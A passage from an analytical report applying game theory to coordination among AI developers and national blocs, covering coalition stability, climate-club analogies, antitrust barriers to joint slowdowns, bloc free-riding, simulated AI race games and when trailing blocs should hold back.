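These models may be too pessimistic, because in them a developer that leaves expects everyone else to stay. Grabisch and colleagues describe work on "farsighted" members, who consider what the others will do next. Suppose one of eight developers leaves. Coalitions of seven and six are also unstable, so two more would leave and the coalition would settle at five. The first to leave would end up with 29.5 instead of 34, so it stays. By this reasoning, the ten developers could sustain a coalition of eight, with a total effort of 66. A coalition of all ten would still be unstable, because if one developer left, the coalition would shrink only to eight, and the first to leave would get 65.5 instead of 50.

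### What could hold all ten together

One remedy is to give members a benefit that outsiders can't have. To keep all ten developers as members, it must be worth at least 31.5 to each, which is what each would otherwise gain by leaving. If a developer's full contribution cost it $5 billion a year, the benefit would have to be worth about $3.2 billion a year, on top of the safety itself. A smaller benefit, worth 12, would still keep seven developers, for a total effort of 52.

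Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would keep their carbon price above an agreed minimum and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In one of his examples, with a carbon price of $25 a ton, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining a club of rich countries that had no tariff, but would gain $44.1 billion if the club had a 4 percent tariff. In his simulations, no country joins a club that has no tariff.

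The penalty works partly because, as Nordhaus notes, small tariffs benefit the countries that levy them, whereas dissolving the agreement would hurt everyone who carried out that threat. A threat to resume the AI race has the same problem. It may still be credible between two blocs, but nine developers are unlikely to give up their agreement because a tenth has left.

#### Asking less of members

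Even a 10 percent penalty tariff, the highest Nordhaus tried, does not get all countries to join when the target carbon price is $100. At medium tariffs, the $100 target produces a lower average carbon price than a $50 target, because most countries would rather pay the tariff than join.

AI developers might likewise produce more total effort if their agreement required less of each member. Suppose each member receives a benefit worth 4.5 that outsiders don't get. If members must contribute the effort that is best for their coalition, this benefit is enough to keep only five developers in, and total effort is 30. If each member must instead contribute a fixed 4, a developer who leaves gains exactly 4.5 before counting the lost benefit, however many others have joined. The benefit is then enough to keep all ten developers in, and total effort is 40.

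#### Making the agreement conditional

A minimum-participation clause makes an agreement take effect only if enough parties join. If the clause requires all ten developers, no developer can free-ride by refusing to sign, because the agreement would not take effect. A developer that refused would get 9.5, like everyone else, instead of 81.5, so each one signs.

But if one developer leaves anyway, the other nine would each get 41.5 by carrying on without it and 9.5 by giving up, so they would be strongly tempted to ignore their own clause. Requiring unanimity also lets one developer that doubts the danger block everyone else. If the threshold were seven, the agreement could take effect with seven members and three free-riders. The free-riders would get 51.5 each and the members 27.5, so every developer would want to be a free-rider.

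Another possibility is an exit fee, since Grabisch and colleagues find that a cost of leaving can enlarge a stable coalition. But a fee of 31.5 would only keep existing members from leaving, and would not attract a developer that had never joined.

#### Paying others to join

The members could also pay outsiders to join. When three developers have an agreement, a fourth loses 1.5 by joining, while the original three gain 2.5 each. Each of the three could pay it 0.5 to cover its loss and still be 2 better off. But each would then get 13.5 by staying and 15.5 by leaving, so they would have reason to leave unless they had bound themselves to the agreement. Carraro and Siniscalco likewise argue that payments can enlarge a treaty coalition only if those who pay are committed to cooperating.

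Payments can also lead to bargaining over who gets what. Nordhaus imagines three regions that gain a total of 300 from an agreement and split it equally. If a majority can decide, two of them can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80. A majority could overturn any other division in the same way.

Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, is more optimistic. In his model, groups can sign larger agreements on top of smaller ones and share the gains through payments of any size. Once everyone has joined an agreement, it lasts even if members are free to leave, because any departure ends the whole agreement and nobody can quit and still enjoy the others' cooperation. With three players, a full agreement always forms, but with more, it isn't yet clear whether they could keep making and breaking smaller deals forever.

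### What AI developers could offer each other

An AI club would need benefits that its members could withhold from outsiders without losing much themselves. The obvious candidates are chips and access to models and markets.

Advanced chips are easy to withhold because so few companies make them. They would attract Chinese developers, which are short of chips, more than American developers, which can already buy them. The threat to cut off supply is also fairly credible, since members of the club might welcome a slower rival, although the chipmakers would lose sales. But extra chips make a breakout faster, so a club that gave its members chips would need to control how they used them.

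Access to the best models has a similar problem. It is worth a lot to a trailing developer but almost nothing to the leader, who would be giving away part of its lead. Carraro and Siniscalco find that shared technology can give members a reason to turn applicants away, because the members' advantage over outsiders shrinks as more outsiders join. A club based on model access might therefore stop growing before it included every developer who mattered for safety.

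Market access seems the most promising. Governments could allow only developers that follow the agreement to sell AI services in their countries. This would transfer no capability to anyone, and it would matter to every developer with customers abroad. It would have less effect on firms that sell mainly at home, and it would also hurt customers if a popular model disappeared from the market.

Companies also share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident could set back the entire industry, yet each company is tempted to let others pay to prevent it. Because such an accident would hurt them all, compulsory insurance might even raise their profits. The paper describes the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, as the beginnings of an industry watchdog, but still very far from resembling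 the nuclear industry's inspection body.

### How competition changes the numbers

Climate treaties are an imperfect guide to AI because a developer that stays outside an agreement also gains on its rivals. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that a developer that slows down for safety directly loses ground to competitors, while society benefits.

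In the ten-developer example, suppose a developer also takes *b* in sales from its rivals for each unit by which its effort falls below their average.

| | No competition | With competition |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort without a coalition | 10 | 0 |
| Largest stable coalition | 3 | 3 |
| Total effort with that coalition | 16 | 6.7 |
| Total effort with all ten | 100 | 100 |
| Benefit needed to hold all ten | 31.5 | 38.9 |

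Competition eliminates voluntary effort, and the stable coalition achieves less than the developers would have with neither competition nor an agreement. A full agreement achieves as much as it would without competition, because nobody falls behind if everyone slows down equally, but it is harder to sustain. If the extra sales are worth 3*b* per unit instead of *b*, the benefit needed to sustain it rises to 54, more than a member's entire payoff from the agreement.

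Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate free-riding from the contest for the prize. His model has three competing labs, each of which counts only a third of the danger its own research adds. They complete the takeoff in 18 months, like the leading country in his other model. Under a common rule chosen in their joint interest, it would take 69 months.

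Without a prize, a lab in this model would delay another month if doing so lowered cumulative hazard (a running total of risk) by at least 0.0075. The racing labs refuse delays that would lower it by as much as 0.083. Free-riding and impatience therefore explain less than a tenth of their reluctance, and the prize explains the rest.

Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race at the speed he assumes, so this result is not a measurement. It also depends on whether the contest or the free-riding is removed first. If racing carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, removing the contest first closes over 90 percent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap. If racing carries a 25 percent risk, the average is 44 percent. Both motives matter, and an agreement that dealt only with free-riding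 would leave much of the problem in place.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability research immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance every other lab's models, so each lab would bear all the danger its research added. In practice, labs publish late and keep some findings secret.

### When danger is reason enough

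A developer that expects to share in a catastrophe may contribute to safety without being asked. The ten-developer example understates this because it puts no upper limit on safety effort, while a real developer can't go slower than a complete stop. Suppose an effort of 10 represents a full pause. If the danger were ten times as great, each developer would pause entirely for its own sake, and an agreement couldn't add anything.

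Fudenberg and Koh use a related argument to put an upper limit on the probability of disaster in any equilibrium of their two-firm model. Either firm can always pause alone, and its rival, which also wants to survive, won't push the risk up indefinitely. Pausing therefore guarantees a firm a minimum payoff, so no equilibrium can be so dangerous that the firm would get less.

Blomquist and colleagues discuss a version of this for states, in which a "privileged group" of actors has enough resources and enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others do. A great power might therefore set and enforce AI safety standards in its own interest and protect other countries in the process. However, Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately could still provoke each other into racing.

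Even the 100 units of effort that are best for the ten developers as a group are less than the rest of the world needs, because the companies count only their own losses. Governments would therefore have reason to demand more than the companies would agree to among themselves.

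## When does treating a bloc as a single player give the wrong answer?

Most of the models so far give each bloc one set of payoffs and one decision. This can badly overstate how much restraint to expect, because the members of a bloc can free-ride on each other as well as on their rivals.

Suppose the ten developers from the previous section form two blocs of five. The numbers are again illustrative. If each bloc acts as one, it counts the benefit to all five members, so each developer contributes 5 and total effort is 50. Each developer gets 50 minus a cost of 12.5, which is 37.5. If one developer then leaves its bloc, its four former partners cut their effort to 4 each, the leaver contributes 1, and the other bloc still contributes 25. Total effort falls to 42, but the leaver's cost is now only 0.5, so it gets 41.5 and is better off.

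A member of a bloc of four would also gain by leaving, but a member of a bloc of three would not. Each bloc therefore shrinks to three members, leaving four developers outside, and total effort falls to 9 + 9 + 4 = 22.

| Who decides | Total effort |
|---|---|
| Ten separate developers | 10 |
| Two blocs of three and four outsiders | 22 |
| Two united blocs of five, no pact between them | 50 |
| Two united blocs of five with a pact | 100 |

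The last row shows how large the error can get. A two-player model predicts a total effort of 100, but the total is only 22 if members can leave their blocs. The model predicts 100 because blocs that acted as single players could agree that every developer would contribute 10, the best level for the group, which gives each developer a payoff of 50. Neither bloc would break this pact, because each developer's payoff would then fall back to 37.5.

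### Three labs in one country

In Gan's model of three competing labs, a similar error can be measured in months and probabilities. Each lab spends a fixed 5 percent of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and customers. The risk is the chance of catastrophe during the takeoff. If the three labs were a single player, they would choose the capability research share that maximises their combined payoff, which is called the common rule.

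| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

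Someone who treated the three labs as one player would expect a takeoff almost four times as long as the real one and a risk of 6 percent instead of 75 percent. These are scenario figures, and Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project. If racing carried a 25 percent risk, the common rule would lower it to 3.8 percent, so the error in the risk estimate would be 21 percentage points instead of 69.

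The difference arises because, as described earlier, a racing lab ignores two thirds of the danger it adds and wants to win the prize. In Gan's baseline, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

Gan removes these motives one at a time. The table shows the result without a prize for speed. If the labs compete for the prize but each counts all the danger it adds, they spend 3.1 percent of their computing power on capability research and the risk is 33 percent. Neither motive alone gets the labs close to 50 percent. The two motives do much more damage together because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same improvement in its chances of winning.

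A single lab can't fix this by holding back. The next table shows what happens if one lab commits to a lower research share and the other two respond as they like.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
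| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, the restrained lab almost stops. By Gan's formulas, its restraint lowers the risk from 75 to 61 percent, and its rivals' response lowers it by another 4 percentage points. The rivals slow down a little because they have one fewer competitor to beat, but they already accounted for two thirds of the industry's danger. The restrained lab has about a 1 percent chance of winning the prize.

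Making labs devote more computing power to safety reduces the risk much less if they are still racing. If a regulator raised every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the racing labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to 4 percent. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord of September 2026, which commits companies to safety audits but doesn't limit their speed.

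If the three labs immediately published all their capability research, they would behave like a single player, as the previous section explained. If they published late or only in part, they would regain some of their reason to hurry. Gan also points out that foreign rivals can read what domestic labs publish. American labs that published everything might slow each other down, but they would also help Chinese labs catch up.

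### More competitors, less safety

Adding labs makes the race more dangerous in Gan's model, even though each new lab brings its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find the same effect when more firms share a fixed pool of resources. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but takes time. As the number of firms grows, they put more of the pool into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

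If there are enough firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that winning the race to AGI is worth 1, doom is worth −1, and losing without doom is worth 0. The race has a 60 percent chance of ending in doom whoever joins. A firm that stays out expects −0.6, because the others race anyway. A firm that joins, with a one-in-four chance of winning if doom is avoided, expects (0.25 × 0.4) − 0.6 = −0.5, so it joins. If all these firms were one player with no foreign rival, that player would be sure to win the race but would still expect 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 from it, so it would stop and get 0.

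The same critical number of firms determines whether restricting their resources reduces the risk. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward. Above the critical number, it also makes AGI more dangerous, so limits on chips reduce the risk. Below it, each firm expects to gain from AGI and uses extra resources partly to make it safer, so limits delay AGI but make it more likely to end in doom when it arrives. Restricting chips might therefore make a bloc of twenty firms safer and a bloc of three more dangerous, though nobody has measured the critical number for real companies.

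Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful than Gan about what one firm can achieve. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, when the labs are nearly level, rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing down only if the prize is worth enough compared with the value each lab keeps even if it loses. It must be worth more than three times that value with three labs, and more than 15 times with five. Below those levels, the rivals speed up. One company's restraint is therefore less likely to spread in a bloc with many labs.

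### Blocs have no average member

*Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026) shows why describing a company by its typical member fails, and the same applies to blocs. A group behaves roughly like its most cautious member if everyone must consent, and roughly like its boldest if any one member can go ahead.

Suppose each of five developers has an independent 20 percent chance of wanting to break a pause. If any of them can do so alone, the chance that the bloc breaks it is 67 percent. If all five must agree, the chance is 0.03 percent. Treating the bloc as a single player with the average member's 20 percent chance gives an estimate that is far too low in the first case and far too high in the second. Blocs of AI developers without a common rule are in the first case, because any member can go ahead alone.

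A bloc's lead likewise depends on its fastest member. If four of five American labs held back and the fifth raced, the average speed would drop sharply, but the frontier would advance as fast as before. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where danger depends only on the most capable system, the other four would give up progress without reducing the danger.

The risk of theft, the weakest-link case from the previous section, depends mostly on the least careful member. Suppose four developers each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing a dangerous model to thieves, and a fifth has a 20 percent chance. The average is about 5 percent, but the chance that thieves get at least one model is 23 percent. If the four careful developers made their models impossible to steal, that chance would still be 20 percent. If the careless one became as careful as the others, it would drop to 5 percent.

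A rival that monitored only the bloc's frontier lab, or only the bloc's average, could therefore miss the member that posed the risk. Inspectors would have to check the leader for signs of a breakout and the lagging members for signs of poor security.

### Promises a government can't keep

Game theorists usually worry about players who break their promises because they gain from it. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls this voluntary defection and distinguishes it from involuntary defection, in which a negotiator means to keep a promise but can't get people at home to carry it out. In his example, American negotiators promised in trade talks to abolish a method of valuing imports, but Congress refused to approve the change.

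AI firms create the same problem. Suppose a government sincerely agrees to a pause, and each of its five frontier developers has a 90 percent chance of complying. If they decide independently, the chance that all five comply is only 59 percent. In the assurance game earlier in the report, a bloc should pause only if it is more than 60 percent confident that its rival will. So the pause could fail even if both governments were sincere and each knew that the other was.

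Full compliance is less likely in larger blocs. With 20 developers, each 97 percent likely to comply, the chance that all of them comply is 54 percent. This figure exaggerates the difficulty for China, since a breach by a company far behind the frontier may not matter much. It also assumes that the government does nothing to make compliance more likely.

Putnam adds that outsiders may be unable to tell voluntary from involuntary defection, and that a negotiator might pass off a deliberate breach as an involuntary one. A government could quietly encourage a company to break a pause and then blame the company. The other bloc would start some races by mistake if it treated every breach as deliberate, but it would encourage cheating if it accepted every excuse.

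### Punishing a bloc for what one member did

A threat to resume racing is a weaker deterrent when it targets a whole bloc. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from earlier, a bloc that breaks the pause gains 1 in the first period and loses 2 in every later period.

Now suppose one of *n* equal members breaks the pause. It keeps the whole gain of 1 but bears only its share of the punishment, 2/*n* per period. If *δ* is the weight it gives to the next period's payoff, the threat deters it when

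*δ* ≥ *n*/(*n* + 2)

| Members in the bloc | Weight on the future needed to keep the pause |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.91 |

A pause that looks easy to sustain between two governments might therefore fail because of a single impatient company. The table probably overstates the problem, since a company that breaks the pause may not capture everything its bloc gains. But if that company became the leader, it might also suffer less than its share when the race resumed.

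The other members would be punished for a breach they had no part in, and in a bloc of five they would bear 80 percent of the punishment. This weakens their reason to comply, since they may end up in a race anyway, but it gives them a strong reason to help their government catch cheats. They are also well placed to do so, because they hire each other's staff and study each other's products.

The rival bloc could make its threat more effective by aiming it at the offending company, for instance by banning that company's services from its own market while continuing the pause. The company would keep its new capability, so this makes sense only if the breach is small enough for the rest of the agreement to survive.

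### Domestic politics can block a deal or make one possible

Putnam describes international negotiation as a game on two boards. Leaders bargain with each other at one and with legislators, agencies and interest groups at the other. He uses the term "win-set" for the set of agreements that the people at home would approve. Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

Suppose two blocs are negotiating the length of a pause, and bloc A wants a short one. Its legislature would approve anything up to 12 months, and bloc B's leaders need at least six, so any length between six and 12 months is possible. If A's legislature would accept no more than eight months, the range narrows to between six and eight, which suits A's negotiators. If it would accept no more than five, no agreement is possible. Domestic constraints can therefore help a bloc's negotiators, as long as they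 leave some agreement possible. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

Approval at home needn't involve a vote. AI companies have a kind of veto if they can move their research abroad, and so does a security agency if it can refuse to admit foreign inspectors. Dictatorships have such groups too. Putnam mentions the Japanese military's special role in approving the London Naval Treaty in 1930.

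Division within a country can also make cooperation easier. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7 percent growth, and the United States promised to free its oil prices. A powerful minority in each government already favoured the policy that foreigners were demanding, but couldn't get it adopted on its own. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, pretended to be reluctant and "let himself be pushed". American negotiators sometimes asked their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports. The governments carried out nearly everything they had promised.

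In a model with one player per country, no government would have had a reason to make the Bonn deal, since each one's official position was against what it ended up doing. The United States is similarly divided about AI. Several company heads and many of their employees want a slowdown that the president has rejected. A serious Chinese offer to hold back could strengthen their case by answering the objection that China would race on alone. It might also backfire, because American opponents could present any slowdown that China supported as a Chinese trick. The Bonn deal is a hopeful precedent but not a close one, because the economic rivals there were also allies, unlike the United States and China.

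### Why American companies can't simply agree to slow down

If companies could bind themselves to a common limit, their bloc would come closer to being a single player without government help. US antitrust law is an obstacle because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price-fixing, and judge most others under a "rule of reason" that weighs their benefits for competition against their harms.

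Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, considers a coordinated pause a hard case. It could be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could easily see it as an agreement among competitors to restrict output, which is typical cartel behavior. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection by requiring courts to judge it under the rule of reason and limiting damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it might protect joint safety tests but not a joint pause.

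There is also less official guidance than before. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of the Biden administration and asked for views on new ones in February 2026. Doubt about the law can by itself prevent cooperation. According to the legal forum Just Security, employees of some leading developers often say privately that their companies would collaborate more if in-house lawyers weren't worried about antitrust.

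Those worries soon looked reasonable when, on 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would give paying customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to any company slowing down by itself. The complaint relies on the companies' own public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that his company wouldn't wait for one.

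The law therefore allows one lab to slow down alone, which in Gan's model achieves little, but threatens joint slowdowns by several labs, which achieve a lot.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Supporters of strict antitrust enforcement also opposed the request. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls it a ruse. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection or existing law could already accommodate it.

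The critics have a point, because leading companies legally allowed to discuss how fast to innovate could also use those talks to protect their position. A narrow exemption would be safer than a broad one. Felstead suggests that Congress could allow restrictions on output only if they address a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, are temporary and are subject to review. Companies could also ask the Justice Department to assess a plan in advance. Gan's results support treating a limit on research speed differently from an agreement on prices, but he cautions that they don't show an exemption would be harmless.

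A law that limited every developer would avoid the problem, since companies would be bound by the government and wouldn't need an agreement with their competitors. But a government may like having a divided bloc. In Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), the White House economic official Ryan Baasch calls it "a blessing" that at least five frontier labs keep overtaking each other. An official who sees the domestic race as a source of national strength has little reason to make the companies act as one player.

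### What happened in 43 simulated races

Role-playing games give some idea of how races between companies interact with races between states. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising that they ran from September 2020 to July 2024. Most sessions had eight to 12 players, who formed teams representing the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, the teams chose policies and divided up their research effort, secretly if they wished, and a facilitator decided what happened.

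In most games, governments raced through their companies by funding them, buying from them or partnering with them. In a large minority, governments raced directly, which often required taking control of companies first. When governments stayed out, the companies raced each other. So the same game could change from a contest among several firms to one between two blocs, and a model that fitted the early turns might not fit the last ones.

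Blocs usually formed along national lines, but some were more united than others. The Chinese government and its company effectively acted as one team and often planned their moves together. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese ones did. When the United States formed a partnership with its AI companies, the companies often still decided whether to deploy the most advanced systems.

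Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. Companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then neglected it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait, but no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

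In some games, one company's behaviour could also bring punishment on its whole country. If the leading firms in one country neglected safety, the rival government sometimes responded with a military attack. When the American presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, other countries could often no longer rely on existing agreements, because the new president had a different win-set in the two-level game.

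These results are suggestive at best. The three facilitators helped to design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper. They had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Nearly half the games took place in Britain, and none of the games they listed took place in China, so the players' portrayal of Chinese leaders may reflect Western participants' expectations more than how those leaders would act. The rules also favoured Chinese unity. Facilitators made it harder for the American government than for the Chinese government to nationalise companies, and China had a single company team, although dozens of firms now build competitive models there.

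Still, the players knew a good deal about AI, and in 39 of the games at least some of them worked in the field or were training to. If people who understand the dangers can't keep a pact for an afternoon with no money at stake, real companies will probably need more than good intentions to keep one.

### When one player is good enough

A government can decide without its AI companies whether to restrict chip exports, admit foreign inspectors to its own facilities or sabotage a rival's data centre. A one-player model is a reasonable starting point for those decisions, although the domestic opponents Putnam describes may still obstruct them.

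The model also works if one developer is so far ahead that none of the others could replace it within the response window. The bloc's restraint is then that developer's restraint. This doesn't describe the United States, where several labs are close to each other, or China. Such a lead could also disappear during a pause, because the others would catch up while the leader waited.

A single state project would remove the contest between domestic companies. In the simulations, coordination worked best after nationalisation, especially when an international agreement supported it, though secret cheating could still make the agreement fail. If a government instead ran one project alongside private labs, those labs would still be separate players, although Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a public project that puts safety first could lead private firms to behave more cautiously.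 Even a complete state monopoly would have factions and, in a democracy, elections, so a one-player model might describe its actions this year but not whether it will keep its promises over the next ten years.

The remaining possibility is that the government enforces a common rule. In the ten-developer example, suppose each government requires its five developers to contribute 5. A developer that secretly contributes only 1 saves 12 in costs and loses 4 in safety, so it gains 8. A penalty slightly above 8 is enough to deter this if the government always catches cheats, or slightly above 16 if it catches half of them. Each bloc then acts as a single player.

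They might then negotiate the pact that requires 10 from everyone. A developer that does only 1 under this pact saves 49.5 and loses 9, a net gain of 40.5, so the penalty must be five times as large. A government that can hold its companies to a modest safety rule may therefore be unable to enforce the much stricter limits it promises a rival.

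## When is it rational for a smaller or trailing bloc to hold back?

Being small and being behind in capability affect a bloc's choice differently. A small bloc is tempted to contribute little to safety because the larger bloc will provide most of it. A trailing bloc may do well to stop racing, even if its rival continues, because it has little chance of winning.

### Small blocs can leave the work to large ones

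The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when a group shares a public good, its small members tend to exploit the large ones. A large member gets so much of the benefit that it will provide the good alone if it has to, and the small members contribute little because they know this.

Suppose the ten developers from the earlier example form two blocs, one of three and one of seven, that nobody can leave. An effort of *q* still costs each developer *q*²/2, and each bloc chooses the effort that is best for its own members.

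| | Bloc of three | Bloc of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Effort per member | 3 | 7 |
| Benefit to each member from a total effort of 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Cost per member | 4.5 | 24.5 |
| Net payoff per member | 53.5 | 33.5 |

Every developer faces the same danger and costs, yet members of the small bloc end up 20 ahead of members of the large one. They contribute less because their bloc counts the benefit to three developers instead of seven.

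The small bloc would refuse the pact that is best for the group, in which all ten contribute 10 and get 50 each. Each of its three members would lose 3.5 by joining, while each of the large bloc's seven members would gain 16.5. The large bloc could therefore compensate the small one, since a transfer of a little over 1.5 from each of the seven would more than cover the three members' losses. It could also ask the small bloc to contribute slightly less. If the three contributed 9 each and the seven contributed 10, the three would get 56.5 each and the seven 47, and everyone would be better off than without a pact.

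A small bloc should contribute more if it is pivotal, meaning that the others can't succeed without it. Suppose an effort of 10 is a full pause, as before, and safety requires a total effort of 85, with any smaller total achieving nothing. The seven can supply at most 70. If they do, each of the three must supply 5, which lowers its payoff by 12.5. If safety is worth 60 to each developer, the three get 47.5 each by contributing and nothing by refusing. But if a total of 70 were enough, the seven could manage alone, and the small bloc would be tempted to let them.

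Small blocs can be pivotal in AI for other reasons. The proposed bloc of mid-sized economies would have about 6 percent of the computing power that it, the United States and China hold between them, so pausing would do little to slow AI development worldwide. But if it built a dangerous model and guarded it badly, thieves could steal the model as easily as they could anywhere else. If its members included the Netherlands, it would also control the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and no limit on chip production could work without the bloc's cooperation.

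### When a trailing bloc should let its rival race

For a trailing bloc, much depends on what it could still win. Gan works out when a country that discovers a breach would restart its own programme. Reversing his condition shows when a bloc does at least as well by holding back while its rival races:

(1 − *p*₂)*χZ* ≤ (*c* − *d*) + (*p*₂ − *p*₁)*Y*

- *Y* is the value the bloc places on survival, apart from any control it wins.
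- *Z* is the additional value of full strategic control.
- *χ* is the share of that control the bloc expects if both race.
- *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of catastrophe if one bloc races and if both do.
- *c* is the cost of developing AI and *d* is the cost of pausing.

The left side is the bloc's share of control if everyone survives, which it gives up by holding back. The right side is the cost of development and the extra danger to its own survival, which it avoids.

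With the numbers from Gan's earlier example (*Y* = 1, *Z* = 4, risks of 20 and 40 percent, costs of 0.8 and 0.2), the condition becomes 2.4*χ* ≤ 0.6 + 0.2, so a bloc should hold back if it expects at most one third of the control at stake. Gan doesn't state the one-third figure, which is calculated from his model and changes a good deal with the inputs.

| Case | Largest share at which a bloc should hold back |
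|---|---|
| Gan's numbers | 33% |
| Pausing saves no money | 8% |
| A second racer adds no danger (both risks 20%) | 19% |
| A second racer adds more danger (20% and 50%) | 45% |
| Survival is worth as much as control (*Y* = 4) | 58% |

With Gan's numbers, three quarters of the benefit of holding back is money saved. A government that wants advanced AI for its economy anyway may not count that as a saving, in which case it should hold back only if it expects to win almost nothing. But Gan also values control at four times as much as survival, which would be strange for most governments. If the two are worth the same, even two equal blocs would each rather yield than join a race, and the game becomes chicken.

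Hostility also matters, because it makes a rival's victory harder to accept. In a related model, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (*Safety Not Guaranteed*, 2022) find that if the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or if the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard leaves a risky technology unused until it catches up. They contrast this with races between highly adversarial rivals.

A bloc can act on its weakness only if it knows about it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study how information affects a race to deploy a dangerous military technology. They point out that a state that learns it is far behind may give up the prize, which lowers the risk for everyone. A state that overestimates its rival may instead put too much into capability and too little into safety. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile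 Gap*, thinks that Americans who expect China to win if the United States slows down are making this mistake. The title refers to a Soviet lead in missiles that American politicians warned about in the late 1950s but that did not exist.

### Too weak to retaliate

A bloc that would rather yield than race, like a player in a game of chicken, can't enforce a mutual pause by threatening to race again.

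Suppose the trailing bloc expects to get a quarter of the control and the leader three quarters, whether both race or both pause. As in Gan's example, a bloc that races alone gets all the control. The first number in each cell is the trailing bloc's payoff.

| | Leader restrains itself | Leader races |
|---|---|---|
| **Trailing bloc restrains itself** | 1.6, 3.4 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Trailing bloc races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 0.4, 1.6 |

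If both blocs pause, the trailing bloc can raise its payoff from 1.6 to 3.2 by racing. The leader then races as well, because that gives it 1.6 instead of 0.6. The trailing bloc now does better by stopping (0.6 against 0.4). Once it stops, the leader does better by pausing too (3.4 against 3.2), which restores the mutual pause.

No pair of fixed choices is stable here. In the only equilibrium, both blocs choose at random, with the leader racing eight times in nine and the trailing bloc holding back five times in six. Both hold back at once only 9 percent of the time. Governments don't actually choose at random, but these probabilities might roughly describe how unsure each is of what the other will do.

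The same thing happens whenever the trailing bloc expects less than about 0.31 of the control.

| Trailing bloc's expected share | Result without monitoring |
|---|---|
| Above 0.33 | Both race |
| 0.31 to 0.33 | The leader races and the trailing bloc holds back |
| Below 0.31 | No pair of fixed choices is stable |

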